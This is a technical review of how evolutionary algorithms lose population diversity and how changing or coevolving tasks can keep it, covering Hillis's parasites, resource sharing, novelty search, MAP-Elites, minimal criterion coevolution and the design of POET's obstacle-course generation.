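# Changing tasks to keep evolved agents diverse: POET and the work around it

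## Why evolved populations become uniform, and how tasks could prevent it

Evolutionary algorithms search for solutions to a problem by roughly imitating natural selection. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, which are usually random, and gives each a score, its fitness, for how well it does at the problem. During selection, candidates with higher fitness tend to leave more copies, and mutation then makes small random changes to the copies. Some algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents. One round of this is a generation, and a run may last for thousands of them.

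When the candidates are things that act, such as a neural network that steers a robot, or a robot's body together with its controller, researchers call them agents. Each agent is scored on a problem called its task, or environment. A task is often a list of numbers (the height of a step, the width of a gap) or a piece of code, so a program can vary it as easily as it varies the agents.

Evolutionary search is often pictured as a landscape in which neighbouring points differ by one small mutation and height represents fitness. Selection moves the population uphill, where it can get stuck on a local optimum, a peak from which every small step leads down although a higher peak exists elsewhere. If the population has members on several slopes, some may still climb the higher peak, but if all of them are on the lower one, only a large and lucky mutation will get them off it. *The Benefits of Population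 Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) defines premature convergence as the collapse of a population to identical or very similar genotypes before it has properly explored the search space. At worst, such a population explores no more than a single candidate searching its own neighbourhood, while the algorithm still has to maintain many near-copies.

Most remedies for uniformity change how the algorithm selects agents and leave the problem the same. Another approach is to change the tasks, adding new ones and perhaps evolving them along with the agents. The most developed example is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), a 2019 algorithm that generates new obstacle courses for simulated walkers while the walkers are still improving on the old ones.

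### How a population loses its variety

Selection on one fixed score removes variety quickly. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb calculated how long the best candidate takes to fill a population with its own copies when there is no mutation. Tournament selection draws *s* candidates at random and copies the best into the next generation, repeating until that generation is full. A candidate below the top score gets through only if all *s* entrants are below the top, so if a fraction *Q* of the population is below the top in one generation, the fraction in the next is *Q* to the power *s*. From this they derive a takeover time of about (ln *n* + ln ln *n*) / ln *s* generations for a population of size *n*. With 256 candidates, that is between ten and eleven generations for tournaments of two and fewer than three for tournaments of sixteen.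 Proportionate selection, in which a candidate's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score, takes roughly 1,400 generations for the same 256 candidates if their scores are evenly spread, but the best candidate's copies still fill the population. Real runs include mutation, which keeps supplying new variants, and the takeover time indicates roughly when mutation becomes the main source of exploration.

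Variety can disappear even when no candidate is better than any other. In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) gave every bit string the same score and ran a genetic algorithm that did nothing except select. Under roulette-wheel selection, which draws each copy independently, all the strings in a population of 100 became identical after 205 generations on average. This took 394 generations for populations of 200 and 818 for populations of 400. In any one generation, about 37% of the strings left no copy by chance, and without mutation a lost string never comes back. Biologists call this random loss genetic drift, and it depends on how the algorithm samples. A scheme that gave each equally scored string exactly one copy had lost no strings when the runs stopped at 100,000 generations.

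Sudholt's survey includes a proof that combines the two effects. The test problem, TwoMax, scores a string of *n* bits by the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. It has two equally high peaks, all ones and all zeros, which are as far apart as two strings can be. The algorithm picks a random parent, flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, and lets the child replace the worst member if it scores at least as well. Unless the population is large relative to *n*, it almost certainly ends up on one peak. The first string to reach a peak produces exact copies of itself, which crowd out the strings still climbing toward the other. After that, the population can reach the other peak only if a mutation flips every bit at once, which for 30 bits has a probability of about one in 2 × 10⁴⁴ per attempt.

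Mutation is supposed to restore the diversity that selection removes, but whether it does depends on the kind of mutation. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to rewrite a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains of rewrites, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, showed no comparable convergence. When a language model writes the variants, then, some of the uniformity comes from the mutation step itself, and relaxing selection will not remove it.

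### Why a poor-looking agent can be worth keeping

Uniformity matters because the highest scorer is often not the best starting point for further improvement, as Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives*. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart, so escaping it begins with pushing them together. A fitness function that rewarded distance between the fingers would eliminate every candidate that made this correct first move. They call such an objective deceptive, and they call the intermediate solutions that lead to the goal stepping stones, which may themselves score poorly.

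Experiments with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and evolve, support this. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared ordinary populations with populations in which the experimenters disallowed harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations combined with later ones to cross fitness valleys that were otherwise impassable. The experiment measured only the fitness of these organisms and does not show how often a robot controller or a program faces the same kind of valley.

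Researchers have built many mechanisms to keep a population diverse on a fixed task. Fitness sharing lowers a candidate's score when many others are similar to it. Deterministic crowding makes each child compete only with its own parent. Both can solve the test function TwoMax, and sharing can do so with a population of as few as three. But Sudholt reports that the ranking of mechanisms changes with the problem. On Balance, a test function whose target switches periodically, crowding fails, and sharing combined with crowding succeeds only some of the time. The best performer on Balance is a rule against two members having equal fitness, which did worst on TwoMax.

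Lehman and Stanley object more fundamentally that all such methods are still guided by the same possibly misleading score. Their alternative, novelty search, drops the score and rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before. MAP-Elites, a later method, keeps the best agent of each behavioural type. Changing the tasks is a third approach, since an agent that does poorly on one task may be the best available on another.

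### What "diversity" can refer to

Whether such methods work depends on which kind of diversity one measures, and the literature uses the same word for several. The simplest is genetic difference. A rule against duplicate genotypes keeps every member of a TwoMax population genetically distinct, but Sudholt shows that it still fails, because the population fills up with strings on the same hill that differ from the all-zeros peak by a single bit. Similarly, the programs in the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues differ in details such as "turn left" or "turn right" within a few recurring templates.

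Agents can also differ in their bodies and behaviours. Two robots of different shape may walk in the same way, and two controllers with unrelated parameters may produce the same gait. Diversity of skills is about which tasks agents can do, and two agents with very different gaits may clear exactly the same obstacles. Finally, the tasks themselves can be diverse, but a thousand distinct obstacle courses are no evidence of diverse agents if one agent can complete them all.

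It also matters whether the agents being compared come from a single population, from separate niches, or from independent runs of the same algorithm. A niche is a protected slot in which agents compete only with others that work on the same task or behave similarly.

Diversity across runs can be a bad sign. Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, evolved simulated soft robots to cross flat ground or a moving bridge, with ten runs in each of four settings. In some runs, a neural network controlled the muscles and evolved together with the body. In the others, the muscles expanded and contracted in a fixed rhythm, so only the body evolved. The runs with the fixed rhythm ended in similar bodies and scored better than the runs with evolving networks, which ended in more varied bodies.

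To check whether the variety was a sign of a thorough search, Mertan and Cheney took the bodies from the fixed-rhythm runs and evolved new networks for them from scratch. In three of the four settings, these robots beat the ones whose body and network had evolved together, so the original search had missed better bodies. They suggest that a body that appears early has a first-mover advantage, because its controller is tuned to it over many generations, while a promising newcomer with an untuned controller cannot compete for long enough to catch up. The winners differed because each run settled too soon on whatever body it had happened to find.

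### Four ways to use several tasks

A task schedule is the rule that determines which tasks the agents face, and when. An example with three agents and two tasks shows how much depends on it. Agent A scores 10 on task 1 and 2 on task 2, or (10, 2) for short. Agent B scores (2, 10), and agent C, an all-rounder, scores (7, 7).

Suppose first that the tasks come one after another and only one agent survives each round. Selection on task 1 keeps A and removes B, which would have scored 10 on task 2, leaving only A, which scores 2, when task 2 arrives. If the order is reversed, B survives and A is lost. If two agents survive the first round instead, they are A and C, and selection on task 2 then keeps C. So a sequence can end with a specialist or an all-rounder, depending on how severely each stage selects, but it never keeps both specialists if only one agent survives at the end.

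People also arrange tasks in a graded sequence so that each one prepares the agents for the next. Lehman and Stanley grant that this can get around deception, but the designer must know the stepping stones in advance, which may be impossible for ambitious goals.

Selection can instead use each agent's average score across the tasks. A and B average 6 and C averages 7, so C is the survivor. C would also win with unequal weights, as long as task 1 counts for between three eighths and five eighths of the total. Domain randomisation, which trains agents on environments drawn at random, works in much the same way, because over many draws an agent's score approaches its average. But averaging favours an all-rounder only if its average is higher than the specialists'. If C had scored (5, 5), one of the specialists would have taken the single place.

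Parallel niches give each task its own slot. A holds the slot for task 1, B holds the slot for task 2, and C, second best at both, disappears. This is the best possible result for these two tasks, with a score of 10 on each. But if a third task were added on which A and B scored 0 and C scored 4, the only agent that could make progress on it would already be gone. Two slots also do not guarantee two kinds of agent, because the same kind will win both if the tasks are nearly the same.

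With transfer, also called goal switching, the algorithm tries agents from one task on another and copies them over where they beat the agent already there. Suppose A had started in the slot for task 2 and B in the slot for task 1. Each would score 2, and without transfer each would have to evolve from there. With transfer, they swap places and both score 10. But transfer can also make the niches alike. If a new agent D appeared with scores of (11, 11), copies of it would replace both A and B, which would raise the score in each niche but leave one kind of agent where there had been two.

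Theory gives some reason to combine separation with exchange. Island models split a population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange good candidates. Sudholt describes a family of specially constructed problems in which a search must repeatedly choose between the right path and a dead end that looks just as good at first. Islands that exchange candidates at suitable intervals solve these problems in a number of steps polynomial in the problem size, while a single large population or islands with no contact typically need exponentially many. The proof does not carry over directly to niches with different tasks, because the islands all face the same task, but the mechanism is similar: separation preserves alternatives, and migration helps groups that chose wrongly to recover. Island models have returned in systems that evolve programs with language models, such as *TurboEvolve*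 (2026), where redundant candidates waste an expensive budget.

### Specialists and all-rounders

Biologists have studied this problem for longer. *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of how pathogens evolve to infect few or many hosts, goes back to the ecologist Richard Levins, who asked why every species isn't a generalist when environments vary everywhere. His models assumed that being good in one environment means being worse in another. The outcome then depended on the shape of that trade-off, whether the environment varied in space or in time, and how coarse the variation was. Among the three agents, whether C scores (7, 7) or (5, 5) likewise depends on the shape of the trade-off, and niches differ from a sequence much as variation in space differs from variation in time.

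Experiments give less clear results than the models. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, a study of yeast, summarises earlier work as showing that constant environments tend to produce specialists and variable ones generalists, with exceptions. In *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist*, biologists alternated mite populations between wheat and brome, a grass on which the mites could not sustain themselves. Theory predicted generalists, but the populations died out, though more slowly than on brome alone. The switching may have been too fast for them to adapt. The same paper cites other experiments in which changing environments led to diversification among or within populations. In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, which used digital organisms, cyclic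 change favoured variation itself.

Changing the environment can therefore produce specialists, generalists, more variety or extinction, and the same is probably true of evolved agents. When does changing the tasks keep agents diverse rather than push them towards a single generalist?

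## Coevolving problems and protected niches before POET, 1990 to 2018

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) let test cases evolve along with the solutions they tested. The result drew wide attention to coevolution, in which populations that affect one another's scores evolve together. Hillis was trying to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items at two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Designers want the shortest list that sorts any input. For 16 items, Bose and Nelson published a network with 65 steps in 1962 and conjectured that it was the shortest possible. Within seven years others had found networks with 63, 62 and then 60 steps.

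Sorting networks are easy to score because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything. Testing a 16-item network completely therefore takes only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sequences, and a random sample of them gives a reasonable estimate. In Hillis's program, each genome held two copies of every step. The network got one step where the copies agreed and both where they differed, so networks ranged from 60 to 120 steps. All of them began with the same 32 opening steps, which most of the best known designs share, and the rest were random. The population of 65,536 networks occupied a grid. Only the better-scoring half reproduced, mating with near neighbours and leaving their offspring in the same place.

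These runs converged prematurely. One network, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread until their variants made up most of the population. Where there were several, each took over its own region of the grid, which preserved some variety. But crosses between regions produced networks that did not work, and the population usually made no further progress once the borders had formed. The best network had 65 steps, as many as the 1962 design. After a few generations almost every network sorted almost every test sequence, so much of the testing was wasted.

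Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites, to the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences. Each network was scored on the parasite at its location, and the parasite's score was the number of its sequences that the network failed to sort. With parasites, the best network had 61 steps, one more than the record. The runs were also consistently faster, because each network faced only a few tests and those tests were hard.

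He argues that the parasites penalise common designs. If many networks share the same flaw, test sets that expose it multiply, and those networks lose their advantage. Uncommon designs face less of this pressure. Runs with a fixed criterion tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

The experiment is limited evidence about diversity because Hillis reported the best networks, not the spread of results, and did not measure how different the networks in a population were. Testing also took less computation, which allowed longer runs and could account for part of the improvement. He also tried test cases that varied over time or from place to place without evolving, but he described only the evolving ones in detail, so it is unclear how much the evolution of the tests contributed beyond the fact that they changed.

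### How coevolution fails

Networks and parasites compete, with one side gaining when the other loses. Such systems often fail through cycling or disengagement.

Cycling can happen when "better than" is circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and two players compete on whichever number differs less between them, with the higher value winning. Take A = (1, 6), B = (4, 5) and C = (2, 4). A beats B and B beats C on the second number, but C beats A on the first. A population of B's is replaced by A's, then C's, then B's again, so it ends up where it began even though each newcomer beat the players it replaced. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) uses simple number games to show how such circular relations produce oscillation. It separates a player's performance against its current opponents from its performance on an outside measure,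 because the first can look good while the second does not improve.

Disengagement happens when one side becomes much stronger than the other. If every test defeats every network, all the networks score zero and selection cannot favor any of them. The population then drifts, and the selection-only experiment by Gulayeva and colleagues showed that drift alone can make a population uniform. A parasite with 10 to 20 tests gives a graded score, which may have made total defeat less likely in the sorting experiment.

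One remedy for disengagement is to make the parasites less virulent, by rewarding them most when they beat some but not all of their hosts. *Caring versus Sharing* compares this with resource sharing, a standard way to maintain diversity, in a simple matching game. Moderate virulence worked quite differently from resource sharing. It kept the two sides engaged by preserving differences among the scores, and it made coevolution less likely to halt at a mediocre stable state. Disengagement remained a problem, and *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) proposed another remedy, designed to work in any domain without calibration.

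### Paying more for rare abilities

Resource sharing gives each test case a limited reward, which the agents that solve it share. In the simplest version, they split one point equally. If nine agents solve tests 1 and 2 and a tenth solves only test 3, each of the nine gets 2/9 of a point and the tenth gets a whole point. The tenth agent's descendants will therefore multiply, which shrinks each one's share of test 3. The rewards are equal when the common kind is about twice as numerous as the rare kind, so both can stay in the population indefinitely. Lexicase selection, a later method that applies test cases one at a time, also protects agents with unusual strengths.

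In the late 1990s, Juillé and Pollack combined resource sharing with coevolution and attributed their good results to coevolution. *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata* (Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield, 1999) tested the two techniques separately. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. Here, a cell's next state depended on its own state and the states of the three nearest cells on each side. Seven cells can be in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a table of 128 bits specifies a rule. The task was to work out whether a row of 149 cells started with more cells on or more off, which is hard because each cell updates using only a small part of the row.

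The population contained 200 rules. Depending on the method, the starting rows either came from a fixed random distribution or evolved as a second population of 200. The experimenters ran each of the three methods 50 times, for 1,000 generations per run. They also measured diversity as the average number of bits by which two rules in the population differ, which is about 64 for random rules.

| Method | Runs reaching an accuracy of 0.7 | Runs reaching 0.8 | Average genetic distance in a typical successful run |
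|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 29% | 6% | Fell from about 18 to 12 bits |
| Resource sharing | 43% | 10% | Stayed near 17.5 bits |
| Resource sharing and coevolution | 47% | 27% | Rose from about 15 to 21 bits |

In all three cases the distance dropped steeply from 64 bits in the first few generations, as the early winners took over, and the methods differed only after that. Without either technique, the population kept becoming more alike for nearly 800 generations, until a new kind of strategy appeared and variety rose again. Resource sharing stopped the decline, and coevolving the test cases as well reversed it. Maintaining variety slowed early progress. Rules with a moderate accuracy of 0.65 first appeared after 14 generations on average with neither technique, 33 with sharing and 84 with both.

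Werfel and colleagues conclude that resource sharing was the main cause of the improvement. They rely partly on an earlier experiment by Paredis, in which coevolution alone never produced a rule as accurate as 0.7. The rules and the starting rows took turns beating each other, and both did badly against opponents from outside. But Paredis used a somewhat different version of coevolution, and the 1999 study did not run coevolution alone under its own settings. Coevolution also played a substantial role in reaching the highest accuracies in the 1999 study. Adding it to sharing raised the share of runs that reached 0.8 from 10% to 27%, a larger increase than sharing had produced. The distances come from one run per method, chosen as typical of the successful runs, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Still, this is a rare early case in which researchers measured diversity within a population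 as the tests changed, and diversity rose only when something other than the changing tests protected rare abilities.

### Goals that change but share their parts

Tasks can also change on a timetable, without an opponent. In 2007 Nadav Kashtan, Elad Noor and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute evolved simulated systems, such as logic circuits, towards either a fixed goal or one that kept switching during the run. Switching could make evolution much faster, especially for harder goals. The speed-up was greatest when each new goal combined the same sub-problems in a new way. The group calls these modularly varying goals. In *Switching Goals*, a Weizmann Institute account for general readers, Kashtan mentions a large speed-up from repeatedly exchanging an OR for an AND in the goal's definition.

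A small example shows why shared parts matter. Under goal 1, a circuit with four inputs should output yes if exactly one of the first two inputs is on AND exactly one of the last two is on. Goal 2 is the same with OR in place of AND. The two goals require different outputs for eight of the 16 possible input combinations, so a circuit that is perfect at goal 1 scores 8 out of 16 on goal 2, no better than guessing. But if the circuit computes the two halves separately and combines them at the end, changing the last operation makes it perfect at goal 2. If goal 2 were instead a random function of the four inputs, the old circuit would still score about half, but there would usually be no small change that repaired it.

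Repeated switching therefore favours circuits built from separable parts, because they recover fastest. It also helps circuits escape local optima, since a circuit stuck on a poor peak for one goal is probably not on a peak for the other, and selection can move it again after the switch. Switching between random goals has the same effect, but much of what the population evolved for the old goal is useless for the new one. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later built an exactly solvable model to explain why modular structure appears so quickly when the alternating goals share subproblems.

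Modularly varying goals can lead to a different kind of diversity from that in the cellular automata. According to *Facilitated Variation*, simulated organisms that evolve under such goals come to carry information about past goals in their genomes. Small mutations at certain positions, which act as triggers, change one module a great deal and leave the others almost untouched, so an unusually large share of the organism's possible mutants are useful. A population could therefore be nearly uniform at any moment and still be a mutation or two away from solving several different goals.

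This makes the loss in the three-agent example, where selecting on one task and then the next permanently eliminated a specialist, less serious if a small mutation can turn the survivor into that specialist. The effect depends on the new goals being related to the old ones. Learning to switch between two goals doesn't prepare an agent for a third that shares no parts with them.

### Rewarding new behaviour

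Lehman and Stanley's argument against objectives led to a method that leaves the task alone and changes what earns reproduction. To use novelty search, the designer first decides how to describe an agent's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze this can be the point where it ends up. The algorithm then gives each agent a novelty score, the average distance between its behaviour and those of its *k* nearest neighbours:

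n(i) = (d(i, μ₁) + d(i, μ₂) + … + d(i, μₖ)) / k

Here d is the distance between two behaviours, and μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* agents whose behaviour is most like that of agent *i*. These neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier agents. If a robot's three nearest neighbours finished 2, 4 and 6 units away from it, its novelty is 4. The most novel agents reproduce, and those whose novelty exceeds a threshold enter the archive. The threshold changes during the run. Without an archive, the population could leave a region of behaviours and later return to it, and those behaviours would score as novel again.

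Novelty search often finds the exit of the maze, although its score doesn't take the exit into account. Lehman and Stanley (2008) compared it with a search that rewarded closeness to the exit, which almost always failed on harder mazes, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. In a deceptive maze, the robot must first move away from the exit to reach it, and novelty search rewards that move if no robot has ended up there before. In a later paper, Lehman and Stanley found the same advantage for a simulated two-legged walker.

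When the space of behaviours is very large, or when being different has little to do with being useful, a search for novelty alone can produce new but worthless behaviour indefinitely. Quality diversity algorithms, which grew out of this difficulty, look for many different behaviours, each performed as well as possible. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018) describe these methods in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*.

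The earliest of these, novelty search with local competition, scores each agent on two objectives, its novelty and the number of its nearest neighbours in behaviour that it outperforms on the task. A slow, heavy robot thus has to beat other slow, heavy robots, and a light, fast one does not push it out. The method produced several good types of creature within one population, whereas earlier evolutionary runs usually produced one type each, so researchers had to repeat a run to obtain more.

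The performance of local competition depends on how the algorithm defines "different". Gravina and colleagues tested several versions on 60 generated mazes. Some replaced novelty with surprise, meaning distance from the behaviour that recent trends would predict, and others combined the two. The version that added novelty and surprise together solved more mazes in fewer evaluations than the version that used novelty alone. The researchers suggest that surprise helps by sending the search back to regions it had left, which novelty discourages.

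### One slot for each kind of behaviour

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, objected that local competition still leads to complicated dynamics. Agents earn a relative score by competing locally, but they are then compared on that score across the whole population, and crowding shifts the search's focus between regions in ways that are hard to predict. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses fixed slots instead.

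The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid, and each cell of the grid has room for one agent. The algorithm fills some cells by generating random agents, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its agent.
2. Measure the copy's performance and its features.
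3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its own features, which may be far from its parent's cell, if that cell is empty or the copy outperforms the agent already there.

A good agent cannot take over the grid, which holds the whole population, because a copy with the same features belongs in the cell that the original already occupies. But this protection covers only the features that the user chose.

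Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect patterns in an eight-pixel image. The grid sorted the networks by total connection length and modularity. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling. Its single best network was also better, even though the conventional algorithm searched only for the best network. The likely reason is that the problem is deceptive. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft, with fuller experiments to follow.

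Their data also contain evidence about stepping stones. Most of the networks they sampled had a parent from a nearby part of the grid, and none had a parent more than half the grid away. But when they traced the complete ancestry of four networks chosen at random, the lineages passed through many different regions. A search confined to one region could not have followed those lineages. Four lineages are a small sample, though, and their ancestry does not prove that a direct route was impossible. A separate 2015 study by Nguyen and colleagues provided a more direct test. In that study, MAP-Elites found better agents for the cells than a separate search for each cell did.

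### One slot for each task

Nguyen and colleagues introduced the Innovation Engine, which uses slots for tasks where MAP-Elites uses slots for behaviours. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), the Innovation Engine evolves images, and its tasks are the categories that a neural network had learned to recognise from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each category, the system keeps only the image that the network assigns to that category with the most confidence. It mutates one of these images, scores the result on every category, and replaces the stored image wherever the new one scores higher.

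Goal switching, or transfer, happens at every step. A single run produced images that the network recognised with high confidence as many different objects. The ancestors of a successful image often belonged to categories that seemed unrelated to its final one. A search for one category alone would have discarded these ancestors.

In MAP-Elites a new agent can enter only the cell that fits its features, whereas in the Innovation Engine a new image competes for every slot and takes twenty of them if it scores highest in twenty categories. The number of distinct champions can therefore fall, as it did when agent D took both slots, though an image that looks strongly like one object will usually not be the best image of an unrelated one.

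The Combinatorial Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm (CMOEA) applied the same idea to agents that must master several abilities at once. Its niches are combinations of subtasks, and six subtasks give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations. An agent that is good at the second and fifth subtasks survives in the niche for that pair even if it fails at the other four, and later mutations can add to its abilities. The method solved a robotics problem with six subtasks and a maze problem with a hundred. A hundred subtasks have more than 10³⁰ combinations, so no search could hold a niche for every one, and researchers must choose which to include.

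Wang and colleagues point out that novelty search, MAP-Elites and the Innovation Engine all push agents to spread out within a space that a person defined beforehand. The mazes and image categories do not change during the run, so eventually little remains to discover. Parasites do create new tests, but in a sorting problem these tests all come from the same 65,536 sequences. Most contests in other coevolutionary systems also take place in fixed surroundings, such as a board or a ring.

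### A pass mark instead of a ranking

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, removed both the fixed problems and the ranking. They observed that organisms in nature only have to survive long enough to reproduce, and don't have to be the best at anything or differ from their predecessors. Their algorithm evolves two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that try to get through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. A network gains nothing by solving two mazes or by solving one faster.

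Suppose there is one maze that bends left and one that bends right, and some networks can solve each. All of them reproduce equally, even if the networks that turn left are much better at it than the others are at turning right. A mutated maze may then open a third route, which lets networks with a new skill qualify to reproduce, and these networks in turn allow further mazes to reproduce. In one run, the mazes became more complex and varied widely in layout, and the networks took a wide range of paths through them. The algorithm did this without an archive or any measure of behaviour.

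A pass mark also prevents the two kinds of coevolutionary failure from taking their usual form. A one-sided arms race cannot get far, because a maze that defeats every network does not reproduce. But the pass mark alone does not guarantee variety. If every network can solve one easy maze, they all qualify, and the whole population can cluster on that maze. Chance then decides which lineages survive, as in a population where all scores are equal.

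Brant and Stanley (2020), in *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation*, addressed this by limiting how many networks each maze can qualify to reproduce. If the limit is five, the sixth network to solve an easy maze must solve another one to reproduce. This favors networks with unusual skills, because fewer others can solve the same mazes. Resource sharing has a similar effect, but it divides a reward among agents instead of capping how many qualify. The limit maintained diversity without any comparison of the agents' genomes.

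Wang and colleagues published POET in 2019 to try to fill two gaps they saw in earlier work. Once a network has solved a maze, there is no pressure to improve its solution, which is useful only as a starting point for other mazes. The search therefore spreads across many niches without showing how well an agent could do in any of them. MAP-Elites keeps improving the agent in every cell, but its cells never change.

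The other gap in minimal criterion coevolution is that it immediately deletes any new problem that no current agent can solve, even though an agent that solves a slightly easier version might well learn it with some dedicated training. Harder problems can enter only if some agent happens to be able to solve them already, so complexity grows by drift. POET instead admits a new environment if it is neither too easy nor too hard for current agents, and then trains an agent on it.

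## How POET works, 2019

POET starts on one flat course without obstacles, with one agent, a neural network with random weights that controls a simulated two-legged robot. During the run it adds more courses with one agent each, and an agent trains only on its own course. Each pair of course and agent is a niche. Wang and colleagues kept at most 20 pairs active at a time in their main experiments.

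### The walker and its courses

The courses come from a modified version of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a task in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated tasks for learning algorithms. The robot moves in two dimensions and has a hull and two legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. At every time step the network receives 24 numbers. Ten are distance readings from simulated laser rangefinders, and the other 14 describe the robot, including its hull tilt, speed, joint positions and whether its legs touch the ground. The network's four outputs drive the motors. It has two layers of 40 units between inputs and outputs, which gives 24 × 40 + 40 × 40 + 40 × 4 = 2,720 connection weights. Training changes these weights but not the robot's body.

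In each time step, the robot's reward is 130 times the distance it moves forward, minus 5 times the change in its hull's angle and 0.00035 times the torque its motors apply. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt, which otherwise ends at the far side of the course or after 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the agent reaches the far side with a score of at least 230. A robot that stands still loses almost nothing, so stopping in front of a difficult obstacle can score higher than trying to cross it, which makes stopping a local optimum on many courses.

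POET describes each course with a short list of numbers, called its genes. The genes set a minimum and maximum size for stumps, gaps and staircase steps, and the program draws the size of each obstacle from that range.

| Gene | Value when it first appears | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (lowest, highest) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Gap width (lowest, highest) | 0.0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0, 10.0 |
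| Step height (lowest, highest) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | Random, 0 to 0.6 | Random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

POET stores each course as a set of numbers, called genes, and a random seed. Mutations can raise or lower a gene. The seed keeps the obstacles in the same places every time. Wang and colleagues switched off some obstacle types in some experiments. Their main runs used stumps, gaps and roughness, which took five genes.

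### Adding courses

In every iteration, each agent takes one training step on its own course. At fixed intervals, the algorithm also creates new courses before the training step or tries agents on one another's courses after it. The intervals are free parameters. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a later version, created courses every 150 iterations and attempted transfers every 25. The 2019 runs probably used a similar transfer interval, because they lasted up to 25,200 iterations and recorded about 18,900 replacement attempts each. Testing 20 courses every 25 iterations would give 20,160 attempts, and the actual number would be lower because runs start with fewer than 20 courses.

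The supplement to the 2019 paper gives the steps for creating courses:

1. POET collects as parents all courses whose agents score at least 200 on them.
2. It makes 512 children. For each one it draws a parent at random, mutates some or all of the parent's genes and picks a new seed. The child starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
3. It scores that copy on the child, and deletes the child if the score is below 50 or above 300.
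4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, with the most novel first.
5. It takes the child at the top of the ranking and tries every active agent on it, both unchanged and after one training step there. The best of these becomes the child's agent.
6. It checks the score against the limits of 50 and 300 again. If the child passes, the new pair joins the list. Steps 5 and 6 repeat with the next child until enough have joined or none are left.
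7. If there are now more pairs than the limit allows, it removes the oldest ones.

Above 200 points, an agent's score doesn't affect which courses become parents, so a course whose agent scores 205 is as likely to reproduce as one whose agent scores 340. Minimal criterion coevolution had a similar rule, in which solving one maze was enough for an agent to qualify to reproduce.

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about which children have priority. In describing the walker experiments, they write that if too many children pass, those with lower scores get in. But in their general description of the algorithm and in the supplement, they rank children by novelty. *POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019), a shorter account for general readers, also ranks them by novelty, and the 2020 paper describes the original algorithm the same way. Someone rebuilding POET should therefore rank by novelty.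 Preferring low scores would fill the list with the hardest courses that the limits allow, and these might all be hard for the same reason.

A course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbours, as in novelty search, but the distance is between the courses' genes. The neighbours can be active courses or retired ones, whose genes stay in an archive. The formula as written does not rescale the genes, so one mutation of the gap width, a change of 0.4, moves a course twice as far as one mutation of the stump height. It also does not account for what agents do on the courses, so two courses that suit the same way of walking can be far apart because their genes differ. The 2020 version replaced this measure with one based on how agents perform.

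The check in step 3 uses only the parent's agent, so it can reject a child that another active agent could handle. The check in step 6 uses all active agents, including the parent's, so the best score should be no lower than in step 3, apart from random variation between attempts. In practice, the later check can therefore only remove children that are too easy for at least one agent.

Trying every agent on all 512 children would avoid wrong rejections, but it would take a great deal of computation. One training step takes 512 simulated walks, so 20 agents would need more than five million walks, compared with about 10,000 for an ordinary iteration. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) used a compromise that needs less computation when they rebuilt POET for *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*. In each round they made only 20 children, gave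 each child the best existing agent without any training step, then applied the limits, ranked the children by novelty and let two join.

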